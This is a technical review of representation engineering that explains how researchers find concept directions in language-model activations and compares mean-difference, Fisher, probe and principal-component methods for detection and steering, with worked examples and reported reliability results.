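# Three ways to find how a language model represents a concept: reading inputs, optimising outputs and learning features without supervision

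## Activations, concepts and the object the methods look for

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every entry in its vocabulary, the probability that this entry comes next. Along the way it computes many intermediate results, all of them lists of numbers. Representation engineering, a young branch of research, works with these lists. Some researchers try to detect from them whether a concept such as honesty or positive sentiment is present in a text. Others change the numbers while the model runs to make the output more honest or more cheerful. Both first need an object, usually a vector, that represents the concept in these numbers.

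In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 130 papers and sorted the methods for finding a concept's representation into three families. Input reading compares the model's activations on chosen texts. Output optimisation trains a vector until the model's output changes as wanted. Unsupervised feature learning extracts a large set of features and then names them.

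### From text to activations

A tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model common in this research, has 32 layers.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what happens inside one layer of such a model. Attention heads collect information from the vectors at the current and earlier positions; this is how the vector for "it" in "the film was dull and I hated it" can come to hold something about the film. A feed-forward network then works on each position by itself. Neither part overwrites the vector it finds. Each computes an update and adds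 it, so that after layer l the vector at a given position is

h(l) = h(l−1) + attention update + feed-forward update.

h(l) is the original embedding plus every update so far. This running sum is called the residual stream, and this view of the transformer goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). After the last layer, another matrix turns the sum into one score per vocabulary entry, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

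An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. A 20-token text therefore produces 640 activations in the residual stream of a 32-layer model. Researchers also record activations elsewhere, for instance at the output of a single attention head, but they prefer the residual stream because it is the only channel through which the parts of a transformer pass information across layers and positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains. A vector that a researcher adds to the residual stream goes into the same sum as the model's own updates, and every later layer computes with it.

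Nobody can look up a single "sentiment number", because the residual stream has no preferred axes. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get the same output, so there is no reason for a concept to be represented by one number in the list. If a concept has a simple representation, it is a combination of several numbers.

### Concepts as directions

The usual guess is that the combination is a direction. This is the linear representation hypothesis, and part of its appeal comes from the word vectors of 2013, where "king" minus "queen" gave roughly the same vector as "man" minus "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the hypothesis as a sum,

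h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ,

with one vector for each concept present. On this picture the activation at the end of "what a wonderful film" would contain a vector for positive sentiment, another for cinema, another for the English language, and so on. The length of each vector gives the strength of its concept.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form is almost certainly false. The survey argues that the weak form is close to unfalsifiable, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features the claim covers.

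The best-known counterexample is the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the seven days in calendar order around a circle, in a two-dimensional plane of the activation space. A single direction can't represent this circle, because projecting it onto a line puts days from opposite sides next to each other. The circle also affects the model's answers. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". When the researchers replaced the activation's position on the circle with that of a different day, the answer shifted towards the one that fitted the new day. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation.

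It is less clear whether the positions between the days mean anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved an early activation of Llama-3.1-8B around the circle in equal steps. The output barely changed near each day and changed fast in between. A position between Wednesday and Thursday also did not mean "late on Wednesday". Moving halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step off the circle changed it by between one and two hours. They conclude that the weekdays are seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring. A single direction still does not capture that ring.

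Sentiment is a much better case for the hypothesis. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) found a single direction with positive text at one end and negative text at the other. Erasing that direction from a model's activations removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews.

### The concept operator and its two uses

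Wehner and colleagues call the object that is meant to stand for a concept a concept operator. Most often it is a vector w with as many numbers as the activation has, though some methods use a matrix. They write the search for it as

RI(M, S) → o,

where RI is the identification method, M the model, S a set of texts and o the operator that comes out. The texts in S may exemplify the concept, contradict it or have nothing to do with it, or their relation to it may be unknown. Every method runs the texts through the model, collects activations and calculates o from them. The calculation can be one subtraction or a large training run. Its result belongs to one model and usually to one layer: a sentiment vector from GPT-2 is no use in Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations do not even have the same length.

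The first use of the operator is detection. One multiplies w and the activation h number by number and adds up the products:

score = w·h.

The concept counts as present when the score is above a threshold. If the activation is a sum of concept vectors, and the other vectors are nearly at right angles to w, they add almost nothing to the dot product and the score measures the one concept. Tigges and colleagues scored the tokens of ordinary web text for sentiment this way in GPT-2 small, took the most extreme 0.1% at either end, and had GPT-4 judge the words in context. Between 78% and 89% of these tokens had the right sentiment, depending on how they had found w. The score also depends on context. In "You never fail", the score for "fail" starts out negative and turns positive some layers later, once the activation reflects the "never".

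Steering is the second use. One replaces the activation during the run:

h → h + αw.

The number α sets the steering strength, and a negative α steers away from the concept. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (1, −2). The detection score w·h is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. Steering with α = 3 changes h to (2.8, 0.4), which raises the score by 3, to 2. In general, w·(h + αw) = w·h + α‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of w, here 1.

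So a steered activation is guaranteed to get a more positive score from the detector, but the effect on the text depends on what the later layers do with the change. Lee and colleagues stress that a good detection score supports only the claim that a concept can be decoded from an activation, not that the model uses it there. Steering can test whether the model uses it, as well as control the output. A probe is a classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a concept from activations. If pushing activations along a probe's direction reliably changes the model's behaviour, that is evidence that the direction plays a causal part, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same point. The sentiment direction passes this test. When Tigges and colleagues gave a model the opening of a glowing film review and added larger and larger negative multiples of w to its activations, the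 continuations grew steadily more hostile and stayed mostly coherent.

### Three places to start

The families differ in where knowledge of the concept enters. Positive sentiment can serve as the example for each.

In input reading, the researcher specifies the concept through the choice of texts. The researcher collects sentences known to be positive and others known to be negative, then records the model's activations for both, which does not require the model to write anything. The next step is to look for what separates the two sets of activations. The simplest operator is the mean difference, the average activation of the positive sentences minus the average of the negative ones.

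Output optimisation starts with a score for the model's output, such as how much more probable "great" is than "terrible" after "This movie is". The researcher adds a trial vector to the activations, computes which small change to the vector would raise the score, makes that change, and repeats these steps many times. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. The final vector is the operator.

Unsupervised feature learning starts with a large set of activations from ordinary text, with no labels and no score. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of features, only a few of them active at once. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats it as a set of linear probes whose labels nobody knows yet. A researcher interested in sentiment looks for it only after training, by searching the dictionary for a feature that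 is active on enthusiastic reviews, which may not exist.

This classification comes from a February 2025 survey. More than 100 papers had come out in the year before it, so it is an early attempt to organise a fast-growing field. Other classifications are possible, and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) sorts steering methods by whether they need no optimisation, optimise the intervention directly or use a hypernetwork (a network that generates the intervention). Some methods fit no single family. The word "unsupervised" can mislead. Tigges and colleagues also found a sentiment direction by having a clustering algorithm split the activations of 60 adjectives into two groups, without telling it which adjectives were positive. Wehner and colleagues classify this kind of clustering as input reading. That seems right, since the researchers had chosen the adjectives for their sentiment,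 and that choice already supplied most of the knowledge of the concept.

### No ground truth

No ground truth exists for where and how a model represents a concept, so nobody can check an operator against it. Wehner and colleagues list this among the basic difficulties of the field. If two methods return different vectors for positive sentiment, for example, we can't look up which one is the model's own.

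Agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are finding the same thing. Tigges and colleagues compared their directions in the first layer of GPT-2 small by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The mean difference had a similarity of 0.99 with the weights of a linear probe and 0.87 with a direction trained on the model's output, compared with less than 0.03 for a random direction. They interpreted the directions their methods found as noisy versions of one underlying direction.

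Yet the versions did not do equally well. In a larger model, Pythia-1.4b, the researchers took pairs of phrases with opposite sentiment from real film reviews and swapped only the component of their activations along the sentiment direction. This reversed the model's sentiment classification in 53.5% of cases with the output-trained direction, and in 17.4% with the mean difference. The output-trained direction was likely to do better because it had been trained to change outputs under this kind of swap, so its higher score doesn't show that it is the true direction.

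Failure to find a direction proves even less, because researchers may have looked for the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues cite as an example a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black stones from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy on its activations, which looked like evidence against a linear representation of the board. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes were trained to tell "my stone" from "your stone" instead.

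Even sentiment is hard to delimit in a model's activations. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote up 221 everyday events, each with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones and for four audiences. They measured how the activations of Llama, Mistral and Gemma differed between the good and the bad version. Averaged over many events, the differences pointed in almost the same direction whatever the tone or audience, with a median cosine similarity of at least 0.95. In a single pair of texts, though, this shared direction typically accounted for only 17–30% of the squared length of the difference. Part of the remainder varied systematically with tone and audience. Adding the tone components of that part to Llama's activations changed the tone of the output, while the sentiment stayed as requested in 98.7% of cases.

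That remainder could be part of how the model represents sentiment or a separate matter of style that occurs with it, and the measurements fit both descriptions. Lee and colleagues propose making claims narrow enough to test by naming the model, the layer, the exact definition of the concept and the dataset, and by stating whether the claim is that one can read the concept there or that the model uses it.

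## Choosing texts and recording activations for input reading

In input reading, the researcher chooses the dataset, the layer and the definition of the concept before calculating anything. The texts serve as the definition, because whatever differs systematically between the positive and negative sets counts as the concept. The choice of layer and token position determines which activations are used.

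### Where the texts come from

Most papers use an existing labelled dataset, according to Wehner and colleagues. Some researchers write their texts by hand, which takes more work but lets them control what differs between the two sets. Others have a language model generate the texts, which is quick and works for concepts that have no dataset yet, but the texts also reflect the generating model's habits. If its honest examples have longer sentences than its dishonest ones, sentence length becomes part of the "honesty" direction.

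For some concepts, the source of the texts matters little. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) looked for a truthfulness direction in three sizes of Llama 2 Chat. They tried 50 exam questions with answers, then five examples written by a Llama model, then six stock examples with a false answer added to each. They used each direction to choose answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Average accuracy was 57% with the exam questions and 61% with either of the smaller sets, compared with only 32% when they chose the answer to which the model gave the highest probability.

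Input reading needs few texts. Zou and colleagues typically used between 5 and 128. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025, made public in February 2026), measured how quickly the mean difference stabilises as pairs are added. On most of 36 behaviours, a vector from 100 random pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector from 500 pairs, and using 150 pairs raised this above 0.95.

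A contrast pair consists of two texts that come from the same example and differ in the concept. Pairs are better than two unrelated sets, such as toxic posts from one forum and polite posts from another, because whatever the paired texts share contributes equally to both averages and cancels in the mean difference. Differences in topic and slang between the two forums do not cancel, however many posts one collects. Shuffling the partners would still give the same vector, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages.

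### Two templates

The first common template comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) uses a multiple-choice question twice. One copy ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, the other with the letter of the opposite answer. For a preference for quick rewards, a pair could look like this:

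> Would you rather have 20 euros today or 200 euros in a month? Choices: (A) 200 euros in a month. (B) 20 euros today. Answer: (B

> Would you rather have 20 euros today or 200 euros in a month? Choices: (A) 200 euros in a month. (B) 20 euros today. Answer: (A

The texts differ in a single token, and the researchers record the activation at that token. They took most of their questions from a human-written Anthropic dataset on AI risk and had GPT-4 write the questions on hallucination and refusal.

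Zou and colleagues use opposed instructions instead. The question and the answer stay the same, and only the instruction in front of them changes. A pair for honesty could be:

> Answer as an honest person would. How many legs does a spider have? A spider has eight legs.

> Answer as a dishonest person would. How many legs does a spider have? A spider has eight legs.

The questions and answers come from general instruction-following data and need not be about honesty. The researchers record activations at every token of the answer because they reason that the model has to follow the instruction again for each token it produces.

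That template is for things a model does. For a concept that a text contains, such as happiness, Zou and colleagues ask the model to consider the amount of happiness in a scenario, and they end the prompt just before the answer. They found that striking examples alone don't guarantee a clear signal in the activations, but even unlabelled texts can work well when the prompt includes this question.

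### Which layer, component and token

Researchers commonly record every layer, calculate one vector per layer and test them all. Panickssery and colleagues did this on 50 held-out questions per behaviour. The strongest effects came at layer 13 of 32 and nearby layers in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion model, with little variation between behaviours. Consistent with this, plots of the activations showed positive and negative examples beginning to form separate clusters about a third of the way through the layers. The change was sometimes abrupt. For refusal, the examples were still mixed at layer 9 but separate at layer 10.

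The evidence on which component to record is weaker. Panickssery and colleagues point out that working on the residual stream spares them a search for the relevant attention heads, which is a practical advantage. The reliability studies below also recorded the residual stream, so they can't show whether another component would have worked better.

The usual argument for recording activations at the last token is that attention gives it access to all the text before it, as *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) explains. Zou and colleagues tested this on a task of judging which scenario is more pleasant. Accuracy was high at the last token of the prompt in middle and later layers, and at the token "happiness" in middle layers.

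A last token is not always a good choice, though. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters answer open questions under two system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's text), one asking for a behaviour and the other for its opposite. They then built vectors from three positions and had GPT-4o-mini score the steered answers from 0 to 1. Averaged over five behaviours and the three models, the unsteered score was 0.35. At the best layer, vectors from the last token of the prompt raised it to 0.95, and vectors from the mean over all response tokens raised it to 0.89. Vectors from the last token of the response, which has access to the most text, raised it to 0.71.

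### When the texts define the wrong concept

The A/B template has an obvious trap. Suppose that B is the positive answer in 70% of the questions. Write b for the part of the difference that belongs to the behaviour, and t for the difference between an activation at the letter B and one at the letter A. A pair then contributes b + t when B is the positive answer and b − t when A is. The mean difference is

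0.7(b + t) + 0.3(b − t) = b + 0.4t,

so the vector partly means "say B". Panickssery and colleagues could always separate their activations by letter, so t is far from negligible. The remedy is to make each letter the positive answer equally often, which cancels t if it is the same in every question.

The direction also reflects other properties that correlate with the concept in the chosen texts, such as topic, length, politeness and the speaker's name. These are harder to spot because they have no labels to balance.

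Even clean texts can specify a concept close to the intended one instead. Zou and colleagues distinguish truthfulness, asserting only what is true, from honesty, asserting what one believes. A set of true and false statements can give a direction for truth but can't define honesty, because a model that states a false belief is still honest.

Opposed instructions can also leave it unclear which concept the difference in activations represents. In the spider example, both texts contain the same true answer, so the difference comes from the instruction. "The user wants honesty" describes that difference as well as "this speaker is honest" does. Successful steering would not show which description is right, because a vector for "the user wants honesty" should also make the output more honest, just as the instruction does.

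Detection is the better test of whether a vector represents honesty or only the user's wish. A vector that represents the user's wish should respond to a prompt that demands honesty but not to a lie that nobody asked for. Zou and colleagues show an honesty detector that registered more dishonesty when a model denied killing a person than when it admitted copying homework. However, these two texts differ in much besides honesty, and a few demonstrations cannot rule out that the vector represents the user's wish.

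Hundia and colleagues' procedure suggests a partial remedy. For the two positions inside the response, they used the opposed system prompts only to generate the answers, then removed the prompts and recorded the activations on the question and answer alone. This prevents the instruction from affecting the vector directly, though differences in length or tone between the two kinds of answer can still affect it.

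### How often the vectors fail

Early papers mostly reported average effects. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on individual questions. They applied CAA to Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 datasets, most of them collections of model-written questions about a persona or behaviour. They steered on every test question at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how far the logit of the positive answer exceeded that of the negative one. The slope of this difference against the strength is the question's steerability. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour it is meant to promote.

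On several datasets, nearly half of the questions had a negative slope. Part of the variation came from the answer format, even though the researchers had balanced the letters and, where they were options, "Yes" and "No". Vectors generally worked better when "Yes" was the positive answer. On some datasets they worked better when the positive answer was A, and on others when it was B. Balancing keeps a constant letter difference out of the average, but the model may still be easier to push towards one letter than the other.

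Both models tended to be hard to steer on the same datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Two models are limited evidence for this, but they differ in size, architecture and training data.

The researchers also tested the vectors on prompts with an added instruction for or against the behaviour. Steerability with and without these additions correlated at 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, though the effects were weaker on average. Vectors transferred better between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved similarly, which is a problem for anyone who wants to steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

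Braun asked what distinguishes the difficult datasets. For each of 36 of these behaviours, Braun built a vector from 250 pairs at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested it on 500 other questions. On roughly a third of all test questions, the vector moved the model in the wrong direction, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. Two properties of the training activations predicted these failures.

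One is directional agreement, which Braun measured as the cosine similarity between each pair's difference vector and the mean difference w. Steering had larger effects and failed on fewer questions when these similarities were high. Low similarities meant that the individual differences largely cancelled in the average, leaving w short by comparison. A typical difference was about twice as long as w in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all differences had the same length, this ratio would be one divided by the average cosine similarity, so the ratios correspond to similarities of about 0.5 and below 0.25. The differences varied little in length within a dataset, which suggests that the vectors fail because the differences point in different directions, not because some questions need much stronger steering.

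The other predictor is the discriminability index d′, which Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, had already applied to this problem. It measures how well the positive and negative activations separate along w. First, one gives every activation h a position on the line through the two averages,

κ = 2(h − m)·w / ‖w‖²,

where m is the midpoint between the averages. The negative average then lies at −1 and the positive average at +1. The index is the distance between the averages divided by the typical spread around them:

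d′ = |mean(κ⁺) − mean(κ⁻)| / √(½(var(κ⁺) + var(κ⁻))).

On the training activations, the numerator of d′ is always 2, so a spread of 0.5 gives d′ = 4 and a spread of 2 gives d′ = 1. If both clusters are bell-shaped and equally wide, a random positive example lies above a random negative one 99.8% of the time when d′ = 4 and 76% of the time when d′ = 1. Datasets with a high d′ were easier to steer and had fewer questions that steering moved the wrong way.

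Changing the prompt template did not solve the problem. Braun compared seven templates, which used different combinations of a given answer letter, an instruction for or against the behaviour, and five worked examples. The resulting vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but no template was clearly best. For every template, the vectors had the opposite of the intended effect on between 29% and 43% of the questions. All tests used the plain A/B format, which may have favoured vectors trained on it.

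This comparison also shows a limit of directional agreement as a measure. Templates with an instruction or worked examples produced much more consistent differences, but the vectors steered no more reliably. This is probably because every pair in a dataset began with the same opposed instructions, so all the differences share a component that comes from the instructions, whether or not it has much to do with the behaviour. High agreement is therefore a useful sign for comparing datasets under the same template, but a poor reason to prefer one template over another.

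Braun concludes that a single direction approximates the difficult behaviours badly, but acknowledges that the evidence is correlational. The evidence also comes from only one model and from multiple-choice questions. It doesn't show whether the model represents such a behaviour in a more complicated way or whether the dataset mixes several behaviours under one name. Tan and colleagues had raised both possibilities.

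### Using the geometry to choose a layer

A researcher can calculate the discriminability index (d′) at every layer from activations already recorded, without running the model again. In November 2026 Hundia and colleagues used it to shorten the search for a good layer. A full search over 22 layers and five steering strengths takes 110 steered runs for each behaviour. They steered only at the layer with the highest d′, which takes 5 runs, or at the top three, which takes 15.

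They tested this on five behaviours in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The table gives the median share of the best layer's improvement that the shorter search recovered.

| Texts and recording position | Highest-d′ layer only | Best of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Open answers, mean over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Open answers, last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
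| Open answers, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

Three layers are usually enough, but in some cases they score far below the best layer, which the medians don't show. For hallucination in Llama, with vectors from the last token of the prompt, the top three layers reached a score of 0.60 while the best layer reached 0.97. The test sets were small, with 50 multiple-choice questions or 32 open ones per behaviour. The method does not narrow the search for the strength, and the researchers still tried all five values at every layer they kept.

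Hundia and colleagues also tried to use the position κ to check individual outputs, where a positive value should mean that the steered answer shows the behaviour. On multiple-choice questions, the correlation between the sign of κ and the actual answer was at least 0.92 in all three models for the three behaviours with a d′ of roughly 5 to 10. For survival instinct and sycophancy, where d′ was about 1.7 to 2.5, the correlation was between −0.07 and 0.30. On open answers, the results varied widely between behaviours, models and recording positions, so κ is not yet a dependable check on the free text that most people want to steer.

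## Calculating a direction from labelled activations

The recorded activations form two clouds of points, one for the positive examples and one for the negative. The common ways to calculate a direction from these clouds differ mainly in how they treat the spread within each cloud, which is unrelated to the concept.

An invented example with two numbers per activation shows how much the results can differ. The positive examples average (2, 1) and the negative ones (0, 0). In both classes, the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1, so their standard deviations are 2 and 1. The noise is normally distributed and independent between the two numbers and between the two texts of a contrast pair.

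The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. In the example, using either number alone gives 0.76, because the class averages are one standard deviation apart in both cases.

### The mean difference

The mean difference is

Δμ = μ₊ − μ₋ = (2, 1) − (0, 0) = (2, 1),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two averages. Scaled to length 1, it is (0.89, 0.45). Along this direction the averages lie 2.24 apart and the scores have a standard deviation of 1.84. The discriminability index d′ is therefore 2.24/1.84 = 1.21, and the AUROC is about 0.80.

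The calculation has no settings to tune. The length of Δμ is also meaningful, because adding Δμ once moves the negative average exactly onto the positive one.

### The Fisher discriminant

The mean difference depends mostly on the first number, which is also the noisier one. A better detector would take the noise into account. The Fisher discriminant, a classical tool of statistics, is the direction w with the largest possible

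(w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw).

Σ is the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how much each number varies inside a class and how the numbers vary together. The ratio is the square of d′. It is largest when Σw points the same way as Δμ, which gives

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ.

In the example, this divides the first component of Δμ by 4 and the second by 1. The result is (0.5, 1), or (0.45, 0.89) when scaled to length 1, and the AUROC rises to 0.84. No other score has a higher AUROC when both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance.

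With real activations Σ has no inverse. An activation of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, and a few hundred examples cannot show how the activations vary in all 4,096 dimensions. The standard remedy adds a constant λ to each variance:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for the noise. As λ grows, the differences between the variances matter less and the direction approaches the mean difference. In the example, λ = 2 gives the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), between the other two directions, with an AUROC of 0.83.

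### Linear probes

A linear probe reaches its direction by training. The most common kind, logistic regression, turns the score into a probability that the example is positive,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

and adjusts w and the offset b until the probabilities fit the labels. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, show that the first training step from w = 0 goes exactly in the direction of the mean difference. At that point every example has a probability of one half, so all examples count equally. Later steps depend mostly on the examples that the probe still gets wrong, and w turns away from Δμ. With plenty of data and bell-shaped classes of equal covariance, it ends at the Fisher discriminant.

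Researchers rarely have that much data. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, some direction usually separates the training classes perfectly. The weights can then grow without limit, and w approaches the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes. A penalty on the length of w prevents this growth, and a very strong penalty keeps the direction of w close to that of the mean difference. Two researchers can therefore get different directions from the same activations if they choose different penalties.

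The length of w determines how steeply the probability rises with the score, but it doesn't indicate how far to move an activation. Inference-time intervention, an early steering method based on probes, therefore rescales the vector to the standard deviation of the activations along its direction.

Wehner and colleagues list several variations. Some researchers train small neural networks as probes, which can detect non-linear patterns but do not provide a single direction. Others cluster the pair differences and train one probe per cluster, in case the concept has several aspects. Contrast-Consistent Search trains a probe without labels by requiring consistent answers for a statement and its negation.

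### Principal components

Zou and colleagues, whose opposed instructions for honesty appeared in the previous section, use principal component analysis. They calculate the difference between the two activations in each pair, then find the first principal component, which is the direction along which these differences spread most. They expect the concept to be what varies most between the paired texts.

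The result depends heavily on whether one first subtracts the average difference, as standard principal component analysis does. Without this centring, the calculation finds the unit vector w that maximises the average of (w·d)², where d is a pair's difference. Both texts of a pair contribute noise, so the noise variances of d are 8 and 2. Adding the contribution of Δμ gives a matrix with rows (12, 2) and (2, 3). Its leading direction is (0.98, 0.21), with an AUROC of about 0.78. The noise moves the result away from the mean difference and towards the first axis.

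Centring the differences makes this worse because it subtracts their average, which is Δμ, and leaves only the noise. The first principal component is then (1, 0), the axis with the most noise. It still has an AUROC of 0.76, but only because the classes happen to differ along that axis too. If they differed only in the second number, this direction would not separate them.

| Calculation | Direction at length 1 | AUROC |
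|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (0.89, 0.45) | 0.80 |
| Fisher discriminant | (0.45, 0.89) | 0.84 |
| First principal component of pair differences, uncentred | (0.98, 0.21) | 0.78 |
| First principal component of pair differences, centred | (1, 0) | 0.76 |
| First principal component of all activations, centred | (0.99, 0.13) | 0.77 |

Im and Li object that the method fails even in the ideal case, where every pair differs by the same vector, because the differences then have no variance and so no first component. This is true only if the differences are centred, and without centring the method returns exactly the shared vector. The centred version also recovers that vector if the two texts are swapped in a random half of the pairs, because the average difference is then close to zero and centring removes almost nothing.

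The uncentred version works well when the squared length of Δμ is much larger than the noise variance of the differences in any one direction. The example doesn't meet this condition, since the squared length is 5 and the variance is 8. Closely matched pairs reduce the variance because their shared noise cancels. The mean difference depends less on good matching, since independent noise averages out over many pairs. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the researcher needs the labels to decide which end is positive.

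The problem also occurs in real activations. Im and Li plotted a Llama chat model's activations for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. The positive and negative examples differed along a direction nearly perpendicular to the first principal component.

### Matrices instead of a vector

Adding a vector moves every activation by the same amount, while a matrix can make the change depend on the activation. Wehner and colleagues describe several such matrix operators, two of which use the same statistics as the methods above.

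Mean-and-covariance matching changes the negative cloud so that it has both the average and the spread of the positive one:

h → μ₊ + A(h − μ₋),

where A is a matrix that turns the negative covariance into the positive one. In the example both covariances are equal, so A changes nothing and the operation reduces to adding Δμ. If the first number had a variance of only 1 in the positive class, A would also halve its deviation from the average.

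A conceptor is a soft filter built from a set of activations. It mostly preserves the parts of an activation that are typical of the set and shrinks the rest. To do this, it multiplies the activation's component along each main direction of the set by s/(s + c), where s is the average squared size of the set's activations along that direction and c is a constant. With c = 1, a component keeps 90% of its size if s = 9 and 20% if s = 0.25.

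These operators can represent a concept that changes the spread of the activations as well as their average. But a matrix for Llama-3.1-8B has nearly 17 million entries, compared with 4,096 for a vector, so the matrix is much harder to estimate from a few hundred texts.

### Filters and patterns

The Fisher discriminant is the best detector in the example, but an argument from brain research suggests that it is not the natural choice for steering. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned against reading a classifier's weights as a map of where a signal is located. Suppose one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers the brain signal exactly. The weights are (1, −1), equally large for both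 sensors, although the second recording contains no brain signal.

Haufe and colleagues call these weights a filter because they both extract the signal and cancel the noise. They distinguish the filter from the pattern, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each sensor and is (1, 0) in this case. They also constructed a case in which the optimal classifier gives a sensor with no information about the classes twice as much weight as the sensor that separates them. The uninformative sensor's noise correlates with the other's, so it helps cancel that noise.

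One can turn a filter into its pattern with

a = Σₕw,

where Σₕ is the covariance of all activations together, including the difference between the classes. In the two-number example with equally large classes, Σₕ has the rows (5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.25). Multiplying it by the Fisher direction (0.5, 1) gives (3, 1.5), which is 1.5 times the mean difference. This holds in general. The pattern that belongs to the Fisher discriminant is Δμ.

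The distinction matters for steering because steering changes the activation. In the two-sensor case, adding (1, 0) imitates a stronger brain signal. Adding the filter (1, −1) also changes the second recording, which a stronger signal would not do. Likewise, adding Δμ changes an activation as the concept does on average, while adding the Fisher direction makes the largest changes where the noise is small.

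The argument does not prove that Δμ steers better, though, because the model's later layers also compute weighted sums of the activation and may be applying filters of their own. If a later layer used the Fisher direction, a step of length 1 along that direction would raise the layer's score by 1.12, compared with 0.89 for a step along Δμ. However, the Fisher step is more unusual for the model because it mostly changes the number that normally varies less. If both steps are scaled to be equally large relative to the noise, the step along Δμ raises the score more, by 1.41 compared with 1.21. The better direction therefore depends on how one measures the size of a step.

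### Im and Li's case for the mean difference

Im and Li define the best steering vector as the one that brings each negative activation as close as possible to its positive partner. They minimise the average of

‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖²

over all pairs. The derivative with respect to v is zero when v equals the average of h₊ − h₋, so the mean difference is the optimum for any dataset with finite averages.

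The proof is correct, but it has little bearing on steering, since the average always minimises squared error. Squared error also weights all directions in activation space equally and does not involve the model's output. Experiments are needed to determine whether the vector that best fits the activations also changes the output best.

Im and Li compared four ways to calculate a direction in a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions on seven behaviours. All vectors came from the residual stream at layer 13. For each method, they used separate validation questions to choose the best of six multipliers between 0.5 and 3. With the mean difference, the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour was 71% across the seven behaviours. It was 56% with a logistic-regression probe and 53% with the first principal component, whether calculated from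 the pair differences or from all activations. The mean difference came first on every behaviour, including when they subtracted the vectors to suppress the behaviours.

However, the vectors in this comparison differed in length as well as direction. The principal components had length 1, the probe had the length of one standard deviation, and the mean difference kept its natural length. No multiplier could exceed 3. Im and Li observe that, for corrigibility, the probe pointed in a similar direction to the mean difference, and they attribute its weaker effect to its shorter length. A larger multiplier might have closed part of the gap.

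The results on open questions were more mixed. GPT-4 rated the answers on a ten-point scale, and the researchers measured how much the rating changed between subtracting and adding each vector once. The mean difference had the largest effect on four behaviours and the probe on three. The probe's lead was sometimes large, as for corrigibility, where it changed the rating by 7.6 points, compared with 2.3 for the mean difference. Averaged over the seven behaviours, the probe changed the rating by 1.7 points and the mean difference by 1.1. The principal components had little effect on most behaviours.

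Im and Li also looked separately at the multiple-choice questions on which the unsteered model already preferred the intended answer. On these questions, the mean difference lowered the probability of that answer for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points, while the probe raised it for all seven, by 1 to 12 points. The mean difference still had the best overall average because it helped so much on the other questions.

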